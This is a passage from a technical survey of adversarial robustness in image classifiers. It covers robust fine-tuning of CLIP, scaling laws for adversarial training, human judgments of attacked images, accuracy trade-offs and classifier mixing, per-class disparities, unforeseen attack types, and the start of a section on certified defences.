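CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give matching images and captions similar features. It can recognise classes it wasn't specifically trained on. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one whose features are closest to the image's. Small perturbations fool CLIP as easily as they fool any standard classifier. Repeating its training with adversarial examples would take a huge amount of computation, so researchers adversarially fine-tune the trained image encoder on a much smaller dataset.

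*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduces TeCoA, which fine-tunes an image encoder on labelled ImageNet pictures. An attack moves each picture's features away from the caption of its true class, and training moves them back while the text encoder stays fixed. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, this raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The robustness carried over to classes outside the fine-tuning data, but the encoder became less accurate on clean images from many of those datasets.

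FARE, by Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) in *Robust CLIP*, avoids labels and captions. It minimises

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ the original one. The attacked image must keep the features that the original encoder gave the clean image. Other systems that use CLIP's features, such as language models that accept pictures, can then switch to the robust encoder without retraining. TeCoA is more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on, while FARE preserves more of CLIP's clean accuracy elsewhere.

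*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later kept TeCoA's captions and added a similar tie to the original model. Its method penalises the new model when its output for an attacked image departs from the original model's. Over 15 datasets, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 5.0 points and clean accuracy by 8.7 points over the best earlier method.

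## Scaling studies and comparisons with human viewers

The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under attack. More computation might eliminate these errors, since larger networks and more training images have produced most of the progress so far. But some errors would be unavoidable if attacks within the perturbation budget can change some images so much that people no longer see the original class either.

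### A formula for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for a formula that predicts a network's loss under attack from the size of the network and its training data. They trained more than 230 combinations on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, varying three things:

- The network: eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights.
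- The number of synthetic training images: from 5 million to 100 million, with almost no repetition.
- The quality of those images: seven settings of image generators, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) between 35.5 and 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a perfect match would score 0.

The formula adds three terms:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E is what would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, so halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

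Image quality affects the other two values:

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

Worse images raise the floor E and lower B, so adding more of them helps less. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main values to 40 runs with the best generator, then fitted the two quality exponents to runs with three others. The fit also predicted the loss for two generators that they had left out.

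Robust accuracy is estimated from the loss L as 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L, a straight line also fitted to the runs. Accuracy is measured against 40 steps of PGD with a margin loss, which gives figures about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack. The table shows four cases calculated with the published values.

| Case | Size term | Data term | Floor | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million weights, 100 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 71% |
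| Unlimited size and data, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 10^30 operations, perfect images | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 89% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The last row is the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. By the formula, the best use of that computation would be a network with around 3 trillion weights, trained on about 45 trillion different images.

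The formula has also been useful for planning training runs. According to it, the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point more than the old record. The 73.71% network at the top of RobustBench came from the same study. Training it took about six times as much computation as the largest run in the grid, and the formula gives its accuracy almost exactly.

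### How far the formula extrapolates

Extrapolating by a factor of six is a short step, since the runs in the grid differ by a factor of about 1,000 in computation. The largest run took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, and the estimate of 10^30 is 4 billion times that. The estimate also assumes a perfect image generator, although the best one tested had an FID of 1.65.

The height of the plateau depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula that covers the worst generator too. Its floor for perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau from 90% to 87% under the same conversion to accuracy. Both formulas fit the measured runs well, so the runs don't show which is right.

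Every run used a WideResNet and essentially one training recipe, so a better architecture or training method could change all the fitted values. The large vision transformer described earlier, which reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10, suggests that the values for WideResNets do not hold for every architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will require more efficient algorithms and architectures, because scaling up the current ones is impractical.

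*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) supports Pan and Yao's warning that synthetic data may inflate robustness scores. Synthetic training data helps most on the test images that most resemble it, and training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them. If so, D partly measures how likely the training set is to contain near-copies of test images.

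### Slow and fast scaling in other studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a gloomier result a few months earlier. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, with or without a million synthetic images. They then took the most robust network at each level of computation and fitted

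accuracy = C · (operations)^0.01.

With this exponent, using ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. Carbon emissions rose almost in proportion to computation.

This formula is no use for long-range forecasts. It has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict more than 100%, and its exponent is too imprecise. An exponent rounded to 0.01 could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.015, and going from 60% to 90% would take about 10^35 times the computation at the low end of that range and 10^12 times at the high end.

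Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published network with a reported accuracy of 63.58% under AutoAttack. They followed the paper and its code closely, but their network reached 59.92%. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, so small details of training can matter more than scale. They trained each configuration only once, which leaves the size of chance variation unknown.

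Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, found that robustness improved much faster with computation when they also added new images. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by training in two stages, a long one with shrunken images and mostly one-step attacks, then a short one with full-size images and three steps of PGD. Pictures from the web have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the image network to match each attacked picture with its caption, as encoded by a fixed CLIP text encoder.

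The table shows vision transformers of three sizes (B, L and H, from smallest to largest) on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. Accuracies are under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Largest training set | Relative computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 11 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million images | 3.4 | 56.1% |
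| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION, 400 million images | 18 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp, 1.3 billion images | 77 | 68.2% |

Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H added only 0.2 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but 2.2 on the larger ImageNet-21K, so a large network needs a large dataset. More varied images helped even when the amount of training stayed the same, as the two ViT-L rows with a relative computation of 3.4 show. From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Debenedetti and colleagues' formula gives only about 1.4 points, but they never used more than a million extra images. They also found that robustness scaled better with extra data.

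The largest AdvXL network, with a billion weights, scored 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The previous best was 59.6%, from a network that took about a twelfth of the computation. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation. This is compatible with a plateau near 90% on CIFAR-10, since 71% is still far below that level and ImageNet has different images, classes and perturbation budget. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a slightly higher ImageNet score of 71.54%, using synthetic images in place of web data. They had to change the training to control oscillations in the loss that led to overfitting.

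*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that average attack success fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. According to a workshop version, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, the study compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. But it tested only weaker attacks: random noise, masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and changes of style. None of these used the model's gradients, so the result gives little evidence about optimised perturbations.

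*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) instead gave models more computation when answering, mostly testing small models that accept both images and text. Better results on clean data didn't necessarily mean better results under attack. The extra computation could help considerably, but only if training had already given the model some ability to follow security instructions on attacked inputs.

### Invalid images

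Robustness benchmarks depend on the assumption that an attacked picture of a horse still shows a horse. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network with a budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled every attacked image at their own pace and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

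On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 percentage points less than for the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. An image counted as valid if at least two of these four viewers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the successful attacks and 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because the attack had given a horse the features of a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

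Assuming people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the predicted plateau, which they attribute to invalid images.

The match is suggestive, but it may be a coincidence. The plateau could as easily be 87%, and the human figure comes from three people who knew what the study was about. Some of their errors were unrelated to the attack, since they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the validity rule applies only to the attacked version, so a picture that was unrecognisable before the attack could count as invalid.

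The finding that attacks change the apparent class of some images is better supported, because anyone can compare the clean and attacked versions. These changes also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like a mixture of horse and dog after the ten-step attack used in training, but the network still had to learn to label it "horse".

### Experiments on human viewers

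Early experiments suggested that these attacks rarely fooled people. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 online participants looked at original and altered MNIST digits. In the part of the study that varied how strongly the attack changed each pixel, 203 participants classified 95% of 5,355 samples correctly.

People can often tell what mistake a classifier will make. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people saw altered digits and tried to guess the classifier's answer. Of the participants, 89% did better than chance, and the group as a whole did better than chance on 73% of the images. People can predict an error much more easily than they can make it themselves, so this result doesn't mean that the digits looked like the wrong class to them.

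Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations could cause people to make actual mistakes. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, to get perturbations likely to transfer, and placed a layer in front of each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 grey levels, which was enough for people to notice but too little to change the class seen by someone with unlimited time.

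Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut off further visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Two controls ruled out simpler explanations:

- The same perturbation, flipped upside down before being added to the picture, degraded the image about equally but no longer matched its contents. If the perturbation did harm only by making the picture less clear, the flipped version would do as much harm.
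- A picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, had a perturbation towards one of the two classes on offer. Neither answer was right, so a preference for the attacker's class would show that the perturbation had influenced the choice.

The perturbations influenced people's choices under these conditions, but the short viewing time was essential. Bartoldson and colleagues note that such images generally don't fool people who have enough time to look.

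Perturbations made using adversarially trained networks affect human viewers more than those made using ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared the two kinds on high-resolution ImageNet pictures, with a small ℓ2 budget. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks could strongly change which object people saw and steer them to a chosen class, while those from ordinary networks could not. Bartoldson and colleagues add that extra time may not help people find the right answer when the images come from adversarially trained networks.

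A likely reason is that a robust network does not respond to the faint patterns that can fool an ordinary one. The attack then has to weaken the features that identify the object, or add features of another object, and people rely on many of the same features. The 2,629 images that fooled the best CIFAR-10 network were therefore more likely to be invalid than images that fool an ordinary network.

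Much weaker effects are also detectable. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that subtle adversarial changes influence people as well as machines. They used a forced choice, in which viewers have to pick an answer even if they see no clear difference. This method can reveal a slight bias across many trials, but a slight bias doesn't make an image invalid.

Perturbations can also contain recognisable traces of the original object. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) showed people 200 perturbations without the original photographs and with the contrast increased. Twelve people labelled each perturbation. They named the class of the original photograph far more often than the 5% expected from guessing, apparently because the attack had worked partly by covering up the object's features.

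### Are more human-like networks more robust?

If robust networks and people rely on some of the same features, making networks more human-like might make them more robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel) compared 144 ImageNet models on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that measure how closely a model resembles biological vision. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, and behavioural ones compare its answers and mistakes with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on distorted or unusual images. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy was explained by the average score on each group.

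| Benchmarks | Budget 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The relationship is weak at all three budgets and almost disappears at the largest, which is only a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness, especially those that test whether a model processes texture as the visual cortex does or recognises objects by shape. Hoak and colleagues see these as a promising guide for building robust models. But with 105 benchmarks and three budgets, some correlations will look strong by chance, and a correlation across existing models doesn't show that training a model to recognise objects by shape would make it robust.

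In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks categorize images as people do. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of them confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with no time limit. Ten people judged each picture.

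Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures made to have it and another network give different answers. The average had to be 50%, because one of the two networks always matched the person's answer. Individual networks could still have scored higher or lower, but none of the four did better than the others. A network with the same class boundaries as people would have scored about 86%, which is how often the majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer.

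Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree noticeably more with participants. This is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' result, because adversarial training only controls a network's answers close to the training images. Reznik and colleagues' pictures lie outside those regions, where a robust network's class boundaries can still be in odd places.

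### What a score of 100% would mean

A perfect score on CIFAR-10 at this perturbation budget is the wrong goal, because a network could reach it only by ignoring changes that matter to people. It would have to answer "horse" even when the attack has produced an image that everyone sees as a dog. A network that labelled every valid image correctly and failed on all 727 invalid ones would score 92.7%.

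This ceiling could differ for another network, because those 727 images came from attacks on just one. Attacks on another network would produce different images, which people would have to judge. Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the benchmark, which raises their own network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human average from 90.5% to 96.5%. In the longer term they want attacks that produce only valid images, but this needs a better measure of what people see than a limit on pixel changes.

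The participants scored 90% on images perturbed to fool a network, and attacks transferred from one target to another are usually weaker than direct ones. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people's robust accuracy under a direct attack with the same budget is unknown and could be much lower.

Invalid images explain only some of the network's failures. The other 1,902 images that fooled it, 19% of the test set, were still recognisable by the study's rule.

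## Lost accuracy and attacks outside the training threat

An adversarially trained network usually classifies unaltered images less accurately than an ordinary one. Papers on new defences rarely show the size of this loss, because they compare their networks mainly with other robust networks. The defence works best against perturbations of the kind and size used in training.

### The gap in clean accuracy

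*VanillaBench* measures the loss for 186 robust models from RobustBench. It compares the clean accuracy of each with several references:

- The best ordinary model on a public leaderboard, the median model, and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra training data.
- The best ordinary model published by the end of the robust model's year.
- An ordinary network with the same architecture.

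A comparison with the best ordinary model mixes the effect of adversarial training with that of better network designs. Comparing models with the same architecture largely separates the two effects, but it requires a published accuracy for an ordinary version of the network. This was available for 90 of the models. For 94 others, *VanillaBench* used a related architecture, and two had no match. The last column of the table covers only the 90 direct matches.

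| Data and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

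On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the typical ordinary network in the last column is 96% accurate, so a loss of 7.9 points roughly triples its error rate.

These gaps are approximate, and the true ones may be larger. The reference accuracies come from earlier publications, so the two networks in a pair were often trained differently. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data, which might have improved the ordinary networks too. Some of the ImageNet reference networks were trained with an older recipe, although a better one exists. *VanillaBench* also counts all 30 ImageNet models as direct matches, including some with altered first layers.

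More robust models don't generally have lower clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget average 93.7% on clean images, six points above the average for the whole group, probably because larger networks and more training images improve both scores. *VanillaBench* picks these ten by AutoAttack score and ignores lower scores from better attacks, so its top CIFAR-10 model is the MeanSparse network, despite the better attack described earlier. The averages over all models don't depend on this ranking. Theorists disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

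### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

One way to recover clean accuracy is to run an ordinary classifier alongside the robust one and average their probabilities. For each class i, the mixture computes

pᵢ = (1 − α) · pᵢ(ordinary) + α · pᵢ(robust),

where α is at least ½. An attacker can usually make the ordinary classifier give any answer with near certainty, so the robust classifier has to be able to outvote it. The ordinary classifier can add at most 1 − α to a wrong class. If the robust classifier's probability for the true class leads every other by m, it contributes a lead of α · m. The mixture is therefore safe whenever m is at least (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 for α = 0.6.

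Suppose the robust classifier gives an attacked cat photograph 0.85 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", while the ordinary classifier gives "dog" 1.0. If the robust classifier has weight α = 0.6, the mixture gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.46, so it still classifies the photograph correctly. On a clean cat photograph, the robust classifier might wrongly give "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.4. If the ordinary classifier gives "cat" 0.98, the mixture gives it 0.63 and corrects the mistake.

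This works only if the robust classifier has high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured the average lead of the top class over the runner-up in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The lead was 0.77 for correct answers under AutoAttack and 0.43 for mistakes on clean images. An ordinary network showed the opposite pattern, with a lead of 0.99 for its mistakes under attack.

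Their method, adaptive smoothing, adds a third network that chooses α for each image. This mixing network is trained to recognise attacked images and give the robust classifier more weight on them. An attacker can also target the mixing network, so the protection it provides depends on the attacks used in its training. In one CIFAR-100 test, Bai and colleagues trained it on a PGD attack that had no access to its gradients. The mixture kept 40.0% accuracy under that attack but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training the mixing network on AutoAttack's main gradient attacks raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.9%, but the robust classifier alone reached 37.0%.

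*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does without the mixing network. It replaces the ordinary classifier's probabilities with a plain vote for its top class, and passes the robust classifier's logits through a function that raises high confidence and lowers low confidence. A search over 512 combinations sets the function's three parameters and α. The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop once the robust classifier has been attacked on a sample of images.

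| Data | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust part of adaptive smoothing | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust part of MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust part of both | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
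| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Robust part of MixedNUTS | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, MixedNUTS gets 192 more right without an attack and 136 fewer under attack. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, with 786 more right without an attack and 87 fewer under attack, because robust training had reduced accuracy more there. *VanillaBench* reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 4.27 points, but that gap corresponds to the 95.23% accuracy of adaptive smoothing.

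Both classifiers must run on every image. MixedNUTS needs 25% more computation per image than its robust part alone on CIFAR-10, and twice as much on ImageNet, where the two parts are about equally large. It also has nearly twice as many parameters.

The robust accuracies are less certain than those of a single adversarially trained network. A plain vote has no useful gradient, so Bai and colleagues attacked MixedNUTS through a smooth substitute, which also partly bypassed the function applied to the robust logits. This bypass lowered measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% to 41.80%. Other researchers may find a stronger attack, as they did for several other networks with added components. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) invite such attempts so that designers don't fit their defences to AutoAttack.

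### Some classes lose more than others

Average robust accuracy can hide classes that have almost no protection. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared an ordinary and a PGD-trained ResNet-18 in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, using CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images. The table shows the two hardest and two easiest classes for the ordinary network. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD at 8/255, which makes the ordinary network misclassify every image.

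| Class | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PGD-trained | Robust, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy the most and improved robustness the least on images of cats. Xu and colleagues found similar disparities between classes with another architecture, another dataset and ℓ2 training.

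They explain the effect with a model of two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional version, suppose the compact class has centre −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has centre +2 and standard deviation 2. The boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the other. An attacker who can move every point by 1 in effect brings the centres to −1 and +1. The best boundary against this attacker is at 0.24, closer to the centre of the spread-out class. With this boundary, errors on unattacked data fall to 1.3% in the compact class and rise to 18.9% in the other.

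The model explains why the gap widens, but it predicts that accuracy on the easier class will improve on clean data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell even on the easiest classes, so something else must cause the general loss.

Ordinary networks are also more accurate on some classes than others. Xu and colleagues describe this disparity as absent on clean images, but their own figures show a gap of almost ten points between cats and cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports the disparity in ordinary networks and says that adversarial training tends to increase it. It also points out that an attacker can concentrate on the weakest class, which is dangerous if that class is "human" in a self-driving car.

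Several training methods try to reduce the disparity. Xu and colleagues give more weight to classes whose errors are well above average, and treat errors on clean images separately from those that only an attack causes. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts the strength of the attack for each class and discourages attacks from favouring particular wrong classes. It reports a 5 to 10% gain in accuracy on the worst class. *GF-Score* (2026), which measures these disparities, lists several later approaches, including one that directly optimises robustness on the worst class.

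### Attacks of another kind or size

Training with an ℓ∞ budget doesn't cover every change that is small in another norm. It also doesn't cover simple movements of the picture. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change values along a sharp edge by up to 255 levels, though the picture looks the same. Any protection against such changes would have to carry over from training on other kinds of change.

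Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested how far it does. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them in six ways that are neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2:

- ℓ1 perturbations.
- Elastic attacks, which warp the image smoothly.
- JPEG attacks, which alter the frequencies that the compressed file stores.
- Fog, snow and Gabor attacks, which cover parts of the image with fog, snowflakes or striped noise.

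The attacker optimises these effects to cause errors. Light snow with optimised flakes, for example, did more harm than heavy random snow.

Accuracies under such different attacks are hard to compare, so Kang and colleagues calculate a score for each attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack).

A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. The last column of the table gives the average score for the six unseen attacks. The ℓ2 budget is also in grey levels, and a budget of 2,400 is equivalent to changing every value by about 6.

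| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8 levels, and ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

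Every adversarially trained network did much better than the ordinary one against the unseen attacks, but even the best had only about half the robustness that specific training would have given it. Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 32 levels improved the ℓ∞ score but made the network worse against every other attack, so measuring only ℓ∞ robustness would have missed the decline.

The ℓ∞ scores cover attacks of 1 to 32 levels. The network trained with a budget of 1 level scores about half as much as the one trained with 16, so its protection must weaken quickly as attacks get larger.

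All the scores may be somewhat flattering, because Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, each aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class.

Training methods that don't use adversarial examples helped less but preserved clean accuracy. AugMix, which trains on images altered by random mixtures of simple changes, raised a ResNet-50's average score on the unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2.

According to a review of earlier work in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, shifting hue and saturation while keeping brightness fixed can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. In the paper's own experiments, ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet pictures overlaid with coloured geometric masks coped with masks of other shapes and angles, but not with masks in new colours.

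*OODRobustBench* (2023) tests 706 robust models. It includes six "threat shifts", which are differences between the attacks used in training and those used in testing. Bai and colleagues report that adaptive smoothing was the most robust model in this benchmark against unseen attacks, ahead of its own robust component.

### Training against several attacks at once

A defender who expects several kinds of attack can include them all in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh compare two ways to do it. Both begin by attacking each image separately under every norm, for example ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Worst-case training then uses only the perturbation with the highest loss:

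min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over p of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Average training averages the losses from all the perturbations. If the three attacks on an image cause losses of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.9, worst-case training lowers only the 1.5, while average training lowers the mean of 1.0.

Tramèr and Boneh tested both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with the three norms and once with ℓ∞ perturbations plus rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every type of attack. By this measure, networks trained with either method did better than every network trained on a single type of attack.

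By the count used earlier for PGD, training with three ten-step attacks per image takes more than twenty times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a variant that picks one norm at random for each update, so it needs about as much computation as training on a single norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) instead builds a single PGD attack that uses all the norms as it runs. Such an attack can find perturbations that separate attacks miss.

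Training on more attacks does little to protect against those still left out. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, worst-case training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 alone, but raised the best average score on the six unseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1 gave worse results than training on ℓ1 alone at the same budget.

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the list of norms with an estimate of how different two images look to a person. The estimate is the distance between the internal features that a neural network computes for them:

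d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) stands for the features, suitably scaled. The training attack may make any change that keeps d below a limit, so a slight warp or change of colour can qualify even if it alters many pixel values considerably. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, who introduced the method in 2020, tested it on CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack that it had not trained on. Counting only images that withstood all five, it had more than twice the accuracy of the next best model. Its weak point is the distance itself, since a neural network's features are only an approximation of human perception.

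### More data without adversarial training

Larger models and datasets might also protect against unforeseen changes without any adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 models, none trained to resist gradient attacks, against the masks, pasted objects and other black-box changes mentioned earlier. Average attack success fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

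These two figures overlap, because the larger models usually had more training data. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of model size was still 12.5 points. By this estimate, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower attack success by only about 2 points. The quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%, while models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

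These trends don't measure robustness to gradient attacks, because the study's changes to the images were random or fixed in advance and had no size limit. The study leaves gradient attacks to future work.

Other experiments suggest that the trend would not hold for them. Kang and colleagues tested a large network trained on about a billion images. It averaged 19.0 on their six unseen attacks, compared with 13.4 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone, but its ℓ∞ score was only 3.0, compared with 2.5. The ordinary ImageNet network in MixedNUTS, which also had extra training data, classifies 86.2% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack at 4/255.

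## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Unlike attacks, certificates can guarantee a minimum robust accuracy. However, networks trained for certification are much less accurate than the best adversarially trained ones. Verifiers can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks at the perturbation size usually used for CIFAR-10.

### What a certificate covers

A verifier is a program that looks for certificates. For each wrong class i, it computes a lower bound on the margin z_y − zᵢ, the true class's lead over class i, that holds for every permitted perturbation. If all these bounds are positive, the image is certified.

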